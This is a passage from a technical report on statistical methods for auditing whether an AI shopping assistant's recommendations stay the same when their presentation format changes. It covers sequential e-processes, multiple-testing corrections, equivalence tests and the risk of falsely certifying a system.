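The savings come mainly from effects that are larger than planned. The average saving was more than 20% when the true effect was 25% larger than planned, and 65% to 80% when it was two or three times the planned size. If the effect is exactly as large as planned, an e-process of this kind reaches significance by the planned sample size only a little more than half the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary test. An auditor who plans for the smallest effect of interest can therefore expect to save a lot on dimensions with large effects and little or nothing on the others.

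Molitor and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which 18,021 people in 15 European countries chose between hypothetical asylum seekers. They checked the results after every 100 respondents. The reason for migrating had a clear effect after about 400 respondents, but one effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800 to become clear. At the end, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, and confidence sequences did so for 20. The kettle audit would probably settle the effect of the default long before the effect of price position, so its stopping rule has to specify which dimensions must be settled before data collection ends.

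### Why estimates are too large at the moment of stopping

Even with a valid test, an audit that stops at significance tends to overestimate the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. The table shows the approximate results that the one-sided flip example must have when its total reaches 20.

| Flips before rejection | Share toward the reference product | Estimated effect at a 10% flip rate |
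|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 62% | 2.5 points |
| 150 | 60% | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 57% | 1.4 points |

Even if the true effect is 2 points in every row, an audit that ends after 50 flips will give an estimate of about 4 points, because a smaller estimate could not have ended it that early. Over many audits with a true effect of 2 points, the estimates at rejection average about 2.6 points. This is the magnitude error described earlier, though milder than in small published studies.

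A confidence sequence still covers the true effect with the stated probability whenever the study stops, so the auditor should report it alongside the estimate. Molitor and colleagues also suggest stopping the study once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it excludes zero. A hybrid rule requires both significance and a narrow interval. If the size of the effect matters to the shop, requiring a narrow interval is worth the extra choices.

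### Auditors who search for failures

Many audits don't sample cases at random. The auditor tries something, sees a suspicious answer and investigates similar cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such a search can establish. They set up two opposed hypotheses:

- The system's hypothesis is that it meets a performance threshold in every subgroup above a minimum size.
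- The auditor's hypothesis is that their search will, within a stated budget, settle on a subgroup where the system falls below the threshold.

Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that the system has a failure, and rejecting the second means that it has passed this audit. Each hypothesis has its own e-process, with a rejection threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can wrongly reject at most one of them and needs no correction for running two tests.

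In the kettle audit, the requirement might be that no more than 10% of choices flip in any product category that accounts for at least 5% of sales. The auditor could test for categories with a 20% flip rate by multiplying the total by 0.2/0.1 = 2 for each flip and by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for each stable choice. In a category where 20% of choices flip, the total reaches 20 after about 70 pairs on average. The auditor can switch categories at any time, as long as each switch depends only on past results.

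A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. Zhou and colleagues proved that until the search budget runs out, a valid test's probability of detecting a pass is no higher than its false positive rate. An auditor who has found nothing in 50 pairs might still find a failure in the next ten.

They also proved that a pass corresponds to robustness across all subgroups only if the search is strong enough to eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Even then, the two correspond only in the limit as the budget grows, so a pass after a few hundred pairs is evidence about that particular search rather than about all subgroups.

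Their first experiment simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions and audited it with several search strategies. Searches that followed a fixed plan often passed the flawed system. A search that adapted after each answer found the failure much more often, and one that was given the failure's location needed only 15 to 25 observations. In a second test, an AI system that extracted social information from clinical notes agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive search concentrated on the weak categories without being given them in advance.

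### Stopping an audit with many dimensions

An auditor may first want to know whether any format dimension has an effect. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine e-processes from several streams of data. The table shows these methods applied to the six kettle dimensions, each tested on its own product pairs with the one-sided multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8. The last two columns give the approximate number of flips per dimension.

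| Rule for rejecting at the 5% level | One dimension has a 60/40 split | All six do |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni: any process reaches 120 | 240 | 100 |
| Average of the six reaches 20 | 240 | Under 100 |
| Product of the six reaches 20 | Usually never | 25 |
| Balanced: mean of average and product reaches 20 | 275 | 30 |

The product rule is fast when every dimension contributes evidence. When only one has an effect, the other five totals shrink and push the product toward zero. The balanced rule is slightly slower than the best rule in each case but avoids the worst outcomes, so it suits an auditor who doesn't know how many effects to expect.

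Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 250 streams. When 75% of the streams had an effect, the product and balanced rules usually stopped within about 50 observations per stream. When only a few did, the product rule hadn't rejected the null hypothesis after 1,000 observations per stream. They also tested a medical image model for biased predictions in ten groups of images. The model was noticeably biased in eight groups, and the product and balanced rules detected the bias first. After they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest.

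These rules show only that some dimension has an effect. To identify which ones, the auditor can use an e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, called e-BH:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the largest with 6/0.05 = 120, the second with 120/2 = 60, the third with 120/3 = 40, and so on down to 20.
3. Find the last e-value that meets its cut-off, and declare that effect and every effect with a larger e-value.

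If the six e-values are 900, 75, 44, 9, 1.5 and 0.3, the procedure declares three effects. It controls the false discovery rate no matter how the tests are related. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) gives a slightly tighter bound. If four of the six dimensions have no effect, the rate is at most 4/6 of 5%, or 3.3%.

The auditor can repeat this calculation after every product pair and stop whenever the list of effects is satisfactory, provided that each process remains a fair bet given the results of all the others. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) identifies this condition and gives a counterexample with two streams of coin tosses, in which the second stream reveals the first one's next toss. A gambler who plays one more round only when the next toss is a win finishes with an average of 1.25 instead of 1,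 so the total is no longer a valid e-value.

A format audit could have this problem if results for item order arrived well before results for price position on the same product pairs. Pairs that flipped in the first test might be more likely to flip a certain way in the second, and the auditor could stop at a convenient moment. Updating all six totals together, one product pair at a time, avoids this problem.

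### Repeated audits of an updated system

Developers update AI systems often, and an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. Suppose the shop releases a new assistant every month and tests each one for an effect of price position at the 5% level. If there is never an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Dividing the 5% equally among 12 releases gives each test a level of 0.42%, which requires about 1.75 times the sample of a single test at the 5% level. If the number of releases is unknown, the auditor can use levels that shrink quickly enough for their sum never to exceed 5%. For example, setting the level for release t to 5% × 6/(π²t²) gives 3.0% for the first, 0.76% for the second and 0.02% for the twelfth. The shop then needs a larger sample each month to keep the same power, and by the twelfth release it needs about 2.6 times the sample of a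 single test at the 5% level.

Online false discovery control is less strict. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that the usual procedures need all the P values at once, whereas an online procedure has to decide on each test before seeing later ones. One such method, LOND, multiplies the shrinking level by one plus the number of effects found so far. With three effects already found, the level for the twelfth release would be 0.08% instead of 0.02%.

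LOND requires independent tests or a form of positive dependence, which is hard to guarantee when successive versions share training data and are tested on the same questions. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) removes this requirement. Its method, e-LOND, uses the same significance levels as LOND but declares an effect when the e-value reaches 1 divided by the level. For the twelfth release, this threshold is about 4,700 with no earlier discoveries and about 1,200 with three.

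Even with an error budget, small changes can accumulate if each version only has to be close to the previous one. Five releases that each add half a point to the effect of price position would all pass a 2-point limit on the change between versions, but the total shift would be 2.5 points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, and proposes error rates that count it as a wrong approval. The kettle auditor can avoid it by comparing the effect in every release with the same fixed margin.

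Between full audits, a cheaper test can indicate whether anything has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each answer for some behavior, such as toxicity. The method uses a small neural network to place bets on how the scores will differ, and updates the network after each result. To tolerate small changes, it divides every payoff by a constant, so the running total grows only if the difference is large enough. A shop could score whether each choice flips between two formats, and order a full audit when the total reaches 20.

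The e-process for an audit should also restart when the provider changes the model, because the accumulated total would otherwise combine evidence from two systems.

### Stopping early in favor of invariance

Most sequential tests allow early stopping only when they detect an effect. *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) notes that neither Pocock's test nor O'Brien and Fleming's stops early to accept the null hypothesis. Other designs can stop early to accept it, but usually because a significant result has become unlikely, which doesn't show that the effect is small.

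*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) describes a sequential test that can establish invariance within a margin. It runs two e-processes. For the kettle audit, one tests the hypothesis that the effect is +2 points or more, and the other tests that it is −2 points or less. The auditor declares the effect smaller than the margin once the two processes are both at 20 or more. If the true effect is outside the margin, one hypothesis is true, and its process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

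At a flip rate of 10%, the margin corresponds to a 60/40 split. To test the upper limit, the auditor multiplies a running total by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for each flip toward the reference product and by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for each flip away. A second running total, with the multipliers swapped, tests the lower limit. If price position has no effect, both totals grow, and it takes about 250 flips on average, or 2,500 product pairs, for both to be at least 20 at the same time. Koobs and Koning also give a single e-process for margins of equal size in both directions. It is based on the square of the estimate and had more power in their simulations.

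The multipliers in this example are correct only if the flip rate is 10%. At 20%, a 2-point effect would mean a 55/45 split, and an auditor using the same multipliers could certify an assistant whose effect exceeded the margin. An auditor who is unsure of the flip rate should bet on the scores of all the product pairs, including those that didn't flip, or wait until a confidence sequence for the effect lies entirely inside the margin.

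## How an underpowered audit certifies a system wrongly

An auditor might test all six format dimensions, find nothing significant, and certify the assistant as format-invariant. That certification is false if any dimension has an effect larger than the margin. The risk of this error depends on power and isn't limited by the significance level. In a small audit, it can be well above 50%.

### The error rate of "certify if no test is significant"

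Suppose each of the six dimensions shifts the choice share by 3 points, so the assistant exceeds the 2-point margin on all of them. The auditor planned the audit around the published nudge average of 8.7 points, which calls for about 520 choices per level, and collected 500. The probability that the assistant passes is as follows:

1. The standard error of each estimated effect is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.16 points.
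2. The true effect is 3/3.16 = 0.95 standard errors from zero. An estimate needs 1.96 to be significant, so chance has to add another 1.01. The probability of that is 15.6%, and a significant estimate in the wrong direction adds 0.2%. Each test therefore has about 16% power.
3. Each test misses its effect 84% of the time. If the tests are independent, all six miss with probability 0.842⁶, or 36%.

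The Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64. The power of each test falls to 4.6%, and the assistant passes with probability 0.954⁶, or 76%. Holm's method gives the same result because its first cut-off is the Bonferroni one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lowers that probability by only about 1 percentage point.

The table shows how often a faulty assistant passes at different sample sizes. In the last two columns, one dimension has a 3-point effect and the other five have none.

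| Choices per level | Six effects, no correction | Six effects, Bonferroni | One effect, no correction | One effect, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% | 93% | 73% | 95% |
| 500 | 36% | 76% | 65% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 54% | 57% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 21% | 41% | 74% |
| 5,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 12% | 34% |
| 9,810 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 6% |

An assistant with no format effects passes 74% of the time without correction and 95% of the time with Bonferroni, whatever the sample size. With 500 choices per level and Bonferroni, an assistant with six excessive effects still passes 76% of the time, so the certificate is weak evidence that an assistant is faultless. A shop that thought the two assistants equally likely before the audit should still think there is a 44% chance that it has the faulty one after seeing the certificate.

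The independence assumption is reasonable for a balanced factorial audit but not for the seven-arm design, because its comparisons share a baseline. If all six changes shift the choice share in the same direction, an uncorrected audit with 500 choices per arm certifies the assistant about 55% of the time instead of 36%.

Planning for 80% power reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 9,810 choices per level, an assistant with one effect just above 2 points still passes 15% of the time without correction and 42% of the time with Bonferroni. Drug researchers once used a similar rule to judge whether two formulations of a medicine deliver the same amount of drug to the body. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) describes how they tested for a difference and usually also calculated the test's power. He compared this "power approach"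 with two one-sided tests, now the usual form of equivalence test.

### Why correction makes false certification likelier

A correction for multiple tests protects the assistant's developer from false accusations by requiring stronger evidence for each effect. But this audit passes a system when the evidence of an effect is weak, so the correction raises the probability of false certification from 36% to 76% without any change in the data. If the auditor also tests the 15 two-way interactions, none of which exist, and corrects for all 21 tests, the probability rises to about 86%.

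The same problem arises in safety assessments of crops and medicines. In *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, van der Voet, Perry and colleagues (2011) criticize studies of genetically modified crops for applying a false discovery rate correction, which takes no account of "false non-discoveries", real differences that the tests miss. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines agency (EMEA), calls adjustment "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests are used to flag possible risks. Guidance from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, describes adjustment as appropriate if researchers run hypothesis tests on safety data, but adds that false negatives are usually the greater concern.

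Auditors still need to correct for multiple comparisons when they claim that a particular effect exists, since a false claim could lead to a needless redesign. An uncorrected flag is a reason to run a follow-up test. EMEA accepts that such flags give no control over false positives for any single risk, and it treats a safety measure that supports a formal claim like any other main outcome.

To certify that no dimension has an effect above 2 points, the auditor has to show that the effect of each dimension is inside that margin, so all six equivalence tests must succeed. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If one dimension really is outside the margin, the assistant can be certified only if the test of that dimension is wrong, which has at most a 5% chance of happening regardless of the other five results. EMEA applies the same reasoning to drug trials that must succeed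 on every main outcome, since the researchers can't pick the most favorable one.

The drawback is a higher chance of failing to certify a good system. EMEA notes that in the worst case this chance is the sum of the individual false negative rates. If each of the six equivalence tests has 90% power, an assistant that deserves the certificate could be denied it up to 60% of the time, or 47% if the tests are independent.

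An auditor can use the same data both to name effects, with Holm's correction, and to certify the system, with uncorrected equivalence tests. Benda (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on the later European guideline. He notes that showing the absence of harm is a different kind of conclusion and that the guideline's treatment of multiple testing does not cover it.

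### What an audited company gains from a weak audit

If a lack of significant results earns a certificate, the company under audit benefits from a small sample, even if its product is good. Suppose all six effects are 1 point, well inside the margin. An uncorrected audit with 500 choices per level correctly passes the assistant 68% of the time, while one with 39,200 choices per level almost always wrongly fails it.

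Random variation in the assistant's answers also helps the company. Suppose an audit tests the assistant on 1,960 product pairs, each shown in both formats, and the true effect is 3 points. At a flip rate of 10%, the audit misses the effect about 1% of the time. Now suppose the company submits the assistant with a setting that makes its answers more random, raising the flip rate to 40% but leaving the average effect unchanged. The audit then misses the effect 44% of the time.

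The choice of dimensions also matters, because an untested dimension can't produce a significant result. In the earlier example of Holm's method, the preselected default was the only significant effect. If the company had persuaded the auditor to leave defaults out, the smallest P value would have been 0.011, for item order. That is above the cut-off of 0.05/5 = 0.010, so nothing would have been significant. The auditor would have certified the assistant without testing the default, even though three of the five remaining dimensions had estimates of 1.5 to 1.8 points.

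A company that supplies the data can influence the result more directly. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a company could alter a sample so that its system looks fair while the sample still passes statistical tests for tampering. Those tests look for a significant difference between the sample and the real data, so they too have little power when the sample is small.

Claims of sameness in AI research often rest on weak evidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory than the original, performs equally well. None came with a numerical margin set in advance, and five came with too little information for a numerical check. The hotel audit's claim that format barely matters also lacked an equivalence test for its format arms. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* does not call any of the 16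 claims false, and researchers can produce weak evidence of this kind without bad faith, since larger tests cost money.

Audits can lend credibility to a poor system even when they follow the rules. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) reports that recent studies of audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring systems, found that an audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. Zhou and colleagues note that guides for AI developers commonly recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Well-chosen suites of that size can expose serious failures, but a random sample of 50 choices per level provides almost no information about a 3-point effect.

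### A rule with three verdicts

A better rule allows the auditor to withhold a verdict. Before collecting data, the auditor fixes the margin and the list of dimensions. Each dimension then gets one of three verdicts:

- **Effect found:** the difference from zero is significant after Holm's correction, and the equivalence test fails.
- **Invariant within the margin:** the equivalence test succeeds, meaning that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.
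- **Inconclusive:** neither test succeeds.

The assistant receives a certificate only if all six dimensions are invariant within the margin. The auditor reports any untested dimension as not evaluated, and the certificate can't cover it.

*Conditional equivalence testing* recommends a similar procedure for scientific studies, but it runs the equivalence test only if the first test finds no difference. For a format audit, it is better to run both tests. With 100,000 choices per level, an estimated effect of 0.8 points would be highly significant (P = 0.0003) but clearly inside the margin. The auditor should report that the effect is real but negligible, and that effect should not block the certificate.

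The table applies the rule to the earlier results for 9,810 choices per level. The third column gives the smallest margin at which each equivalence test would succeed. This margin is the absolute value of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors.

| Format dimension | Size of estimate | Smallest margin supported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected default | 2.05 points | 3.23 points | Effect found |
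| Item order | 1.82 points | 2.99 points | Inconclusive |
| Gain or loss wording | 1.67 points | 2.85 points | Inconclusive |
| Price position | 1.46 points | 2.63 points | Inconclusive |
| List or table | 0.84 points | 2.01 points | Inconclusive |
| Question order | 0.36 points | 1.54 points | Invariant within the margin |

The default has an effect, but the 95% interval for that effect runs from 0.7 to 3.5 points, so the audit hasn't established that it exceeds the margin. Four dimensions remain unresolved even though the auditor planned for 80% power to detect a 2-point effect. If the auditor had left out the default, they would still have withheld the certificate under this rule.

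An inconclusive result can still be informative. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a verdict on one chosen margin. The first price-position audit, with 1,000 choices per level, would support a margin of 4.7 points. A shop could use that figure to rule out a very large effect, but not to claim invariance within 2 points.

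van der Voet and colleagues split the middle ground further. Their four categories for crops are equivalence, equivalence more likely than not, non-equivalence more likely than not, and non-equivalence. The finer scale helps an expert decide what to investigate next, but it suits certificates less well. A crop exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of landing on the favorable side of the middle boundary, and a company could advertise "more likely than not" as a pass.

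Some AI audits already allow for missing evidence. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, allows four results: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. It attributes each inconclusive result to either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) put their own audit of safety benchmarks through a six-point check designed to withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak. None of their results, from two models and five benchmarks, qualified as confirmatory.

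Under the three-verdict rule, a company no longer benefits from a small sample. With 500 choices per level, the 90% interval extends 5.2 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit inside the margin, so the assistant can't be certified. Certification becomes possible only above about 3,400 choices per level, and then only if the estimates are close to zero.

### Official rules on assurance and audit risk

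The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo independent audits at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs how auditors carry them out. These audits check compliance with the Act's obligations, so a format audit would fall under the regulation only if it served that purpose.

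The regulation defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor reaches an incorrect conclusion about compliance, which would include a false certification. One component is detection risk, the risk of missing a relevant omission or error in what the company reports or in the test environment it provides. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. They must choose the sample size "with a view to minimising the detection risk", without interference from the company, and justify their choice in their report.

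The articles and recitals don't mention statistical power, significance levels or corrections for multiple tests, and they set no numerical limit on acceptable audit risk. The closest provision is a recital that suggests, as one option, identifying the margin of error and justifying why it is acceptable. An auditor could meet the sampling requirement with a power calculation, but the text doesn't require one. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) consider the framework ambiguous in several respects and recommend samples designed for each type of risk. The gap extends beyond this law. Singh and colleagues found little guidance on how much data a fairness audit needs.

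The regulation contains something like a margin. Before starting work, the auditor must state a materiality threshold, beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect the conclusions. But the threshold can be qualitative, and the auditor bases the compliance criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. In a format audit, a company could propose a generous benchmark, such as 5 points. An auditor who disagreed could add remarks but still reach a conclusion of "positive with comments".

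Under the regulation, an audit conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. "Inconclusive" is not an option, but auditors who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why. The regulation therefore lets auditors report that they couldn't reach a conclusion, and doesn't require them to treat a lack of evidence as compliance.

Financial auditing has a more precise rule for choosing sample sizes. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, distinguishes between incorrect acceptance, which means approving accounts that contain a material error, and incorrect rejection, which means rejecting accounts that don't. Incorrect rejection mainly wastes effort, because the auditor would ordinarily do more checks and discover the mistake, whereas incorrect acceptance undermines the audit. Auditors must therefore set the sample size based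 on the error they can tolerate, the risk of incorrect acceptance they will allow and the characteristics of the accounts. This amounts to a power requirement, although the standard doesn't prescribe a statistical test.

The FDA's guidance calls it "inappropriate" to conclude equivalence from a nonsignificant test of no difference, which is what the rule "certify if no test is significant" does. Researchers must state the equivalence margin in the trial protocol and base the sample size on the equivalence test. The guidance warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of equivalence trials tend to favor a finding of equivalence, so these trials need special care.

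The financial standard and the EU regulation both cover errors in combination as well as individually, but a separate margin for each format dimension covers only individual effects. An assistant with six effects of 1.9 points each would be format-invariant within a 2-point margin, but if the effects add up, the reference product's share would be 11.4 points higher in its most favorable format than in its least favorable one. A shop concerned about such combinations would also need a margin for the total effect.

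## Testing for invariance within a stated margin

In an ordinary significance test, the auditor assumes that format has no effect and needs evidence to reject that assumption. In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin and needs evidence that it is smaller. A small sample usually provides too little evidence to reject either assumption, in which case a faulty assistant passes the significance test but fails the equivalence test.

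### Two one-sided tests

For price position and a margin of 2 percentage points, the usual equivalence test (TOST) works as follows:

1. Before collecting data, fix the limits at −2 and +2 points.
2. Estimate the effect and its standard error.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is +2 points or more. Subtract 2 from the estimate, divide by the standard error, and reject the hypothesis if the result is −1.645 or lower.
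4. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is −2 points or less. Add 2 to the estimate, divide by the standard error, and reject the hypothesis if the result is 1.645 or higher.
5. Declare the effect smaller than the margin only if both tests reject.

The cut-off is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because each test is one-sided, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its center.

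Suppose the auditor shows the assistant 4,000 product pairs in both formats. Putting the price first flips 190 choices toward the reference product and 210 away from it, so the estimated effect is −0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The two test statistics are (−0.5 − 2)/0.5 = −5 and (−0.5 + 2)/0.5 = 3. Both tests reject their null hypotheses, so the auditor can declare the choices invariant to price position within 2 points.

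The earlier audit of 1,000 pairs, with 60 flips one way and 50 the other, fails to show invariance within 2 points. Its estimate is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.05. The test against −2 rejects (P = 0.002), but the test against +2 does not (P = 0.17). McNemar's test also found no significant difference in these data, so the result is inconclusive. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends reporting only the larger of the two P values, because if that test rejects, the other does too.

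A confidence interval gives the same decision. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between the limits. The interval runs from −1.3 to +0.3 points in the large audit and from −0.7 to +2.7 points in the small one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call the test and the interval "a single decision expressed two ways" in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

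The test uses a 90% interval rather than the usual 95%, but its error rate is still 5%. The interval misses the true effect 10% of the time, falling entirely below it in half of those cases and entirely above it in the other half. If the true effect is +2 points or more, only an interval that falls entirely below it can produce a false certificate. Requiring the 95% interval to fit within the margin would lower the error rate to 2.5%.

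### How many cases the test needs

Suppose first that price position has no effect at all. Estimates then scatter around zero, and the test succeeds if the estimate lands at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. For 80% power, the auditor can afford to miss 20% of the time, and the misses divide equally between the two sides. A bell curve has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard errors above its center, so the margin has to equal 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. With the paired formula used earlier, where f is the flip rate and m the margin, this gives

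n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × f / m²

At a flip rate of 10%, the equivalence test needs about 8.56 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or 2,140 product pairs, compared with 1,960 for detecting a 2-point effect. With separate groups, it needs about 10,700 choices per level, compared with 9,810 for detection.

If the true effect is 1 point, the estimate is only 1 point from the upper limit on average. Nearly all the misses are then on that side, so 0.84 replaces 1.28, and the distance to the limit replaces the margin:

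n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / (m − |δ|)²

where δ is the true effect. The audit now needs about 6,200 pairs.

| True effect | Distance to the nearer limit | Product pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 2,140 |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 6,200 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 24,700 |

If the true effect is 2 points, no sample is large enough, because the test is designed to succeed at most 5% of the time there. Planning for a true effect of zero is therefore optimistic. If the auditor collects 2,140 pairs and the true effect is 1 point, the system will pass only about 42% of the time, even though its effect is within the margin.

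The required sample also rises in proportion to the flip rate. If the flip rate is 40% instead of 10%, the audit needs about 8,560 pairs even if the true effect is zero. Greater randomness in the answers therefore makes a certificate harder to get, whereas it helped the company under the rule "certify if no test is significant".

### Certifying six dimensions together

Each test can stay at the 5% level because a certificate requires all six dimensions to pass. A dimension outside the margin passes at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other five to pass can't increase the chance of a wrong certificate. With the Bonferroni correction, an auditor would need about 5,030 pairs per dimension instead of 3,490 for the same power, in exchange for extra protection that the certificate doesn't require.

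The drawback is lower power. With 2,140 pairs per dimension and no true effects, each test succeeds 80% of the time, but all six succeed in only about 26% of audits if they are independent. For an overall power of 80%, each test needs a power of 0.80 to the power of 1/6, or 96.3%. Misses on each side then have to stay below about 1.8%, so 2.09 replaces 1.28, and

n = (1.645 + 2.09)² × 0.10 / 0.0004

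which is about 3,490 pairs. If the estimates are correlated, for instance because all six comparisons share the same baseline format, the chance that they all pass is at least as high, as long as the true effects are zero.

The audit needs more pairs when there are real effects inside the margin. If one dimension has an effect of 1 point and the others have none, it needs about 6,200 pairs per dimension, and that one dimension accounts for nearly all the failures. If all six have effects of 1 point, it needs about 11,800 pairs per dimension.

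Samples of this size are affordable when testing a model. Showing it 3,490 product pairs in a baseline format and six variants takes about 24,400 requests, which cost roughly $150 at the prices given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human version, with one choice per participant and all six dimensions varied at random, would need about 34,900 people and cost a university about $46,500.

The number of wordings can limit power more than the number of product pairs does. Suppose, as in the earlier budget example, that the effect of price position varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the auditor wants a result that applies beyond the wordings tested. With 20 wordings, the standard error can't fall below 0.67 points, so no number of product pairs would give 80% power for all six dimensions. With 50 wordings, about 9,400 pairs per dimension would be enough.

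The 5% guarantee covers only the certificate as a whole. An auditor who also lists the dimensions that passed is making up to six separate claims, and each could be wrong. If all six effects were exactly at the margin, independent tests would wrongly pass at least one dimension in about 26% of audits. A company should have to pass a corrected test before using such a list to advertise "invariant to item order".

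### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original raise the same statistical problem as a format audit, because in both, two versions answer the same questions and some answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation.

None of them stated a margin in advance, so no result had been defined as a failure. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the number the other six gave was the result they had measured. None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders can't count the flips. For the 11 claims it could check numerically, the audit applied its own margin of 2 points and estimated flip rates from similar models. It found that ten of the 11 evaluations had enough questions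 to test for invariance within that margin.

The audit's sample-size formula assumes a true difference of zero but mistakenly uses 0.84, the figure for misses on one side only. A fifth of the estimates then miss on each side, so the test has 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Lakens uses 1.28 when the true difference is zero, and the samples in his tables agree closely with exact calculations. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, also uses 1.28 in this case, and 0.84 when the true difference is not zero.

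The required samples should be about 1.39 times as large. For MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, the typical requirement rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. With this correction, certifying equivalence takes more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, the opposite of what the audit states.

Correcting the formula makes the audit's verdict on one evaluation firmer. The evaluation in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, used 1,838 questions, and the audit's formula required 2,010. The audit called this borderline because a lower but plausible flip rate would have reduced the requirement to 1,364. The corrected requirements are about 2,780 and 1,890, so the evaluation had too few questions at either flip rate. This doesn't show that the compressed model was worse. The other ten evaluations had more than enough questions at the audit's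 central estimates of the flip rate, and the missing margins are unrelated to the formula.

### Equal averages with many flips

The same work collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. In the median comparison, 12% of questions changed between right and wrong, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. Calculating the ratio separately for each comparison gives a median of about four, leaving out comparisons where accuracy didn't change. Both figures understate how many answers changed, because they don't count a switch from one wrong answer to another.

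In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so accuracy stayed at 42.9% even though a third of the results changed.

TOST would not have shown that model to be equivalent within 2 points, because so many flips among 198 questions give a 90% interval of about ±7 points. With about 7,350 questions and the same pattern of flips, it usually would. The larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't make flips less frequent. An assistant can therefore pass an equivalence test of the average even if it gives a third of its customers a different recommendation when the layout changes.

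Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out even more when the two versions are similar. In a controlled experiment, researchers compressed four models with two rival methods, each five times with different random calibration data, and tested them on two benchmarks. In one of the eight model-benchmark comparisons, the methods differed by only 0.58 points on average, although 17.7% of questions changed between right and wrong. In five of the eight, the random calibration data alone could determine which method scored higher.

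If the audit's claim is about individual recommendations, the auditor should also set a limit on the flip rate, which needs no extra data. With 3,490 product pairs and an observed flip rate of 10%, the auditor can rule out a true rate above about 10.8% at the 5% level, so a limit of 15% would be easy to meet. Because the assistant would then need to pass both kinds of test on every dimension, the significance level would still need no correction. If repeating an identical request already changes the recommendation 8% of the time, the auditor may prefer to limit the excess over that baseline.

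### Prompt wording and answer order on the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how sample size affects both kinds of conclusion. Ku gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and work through the options, and one demanded only a letter. The second and third prompts change the instructions as well as the wording, so they go slightly beyond presentation format.

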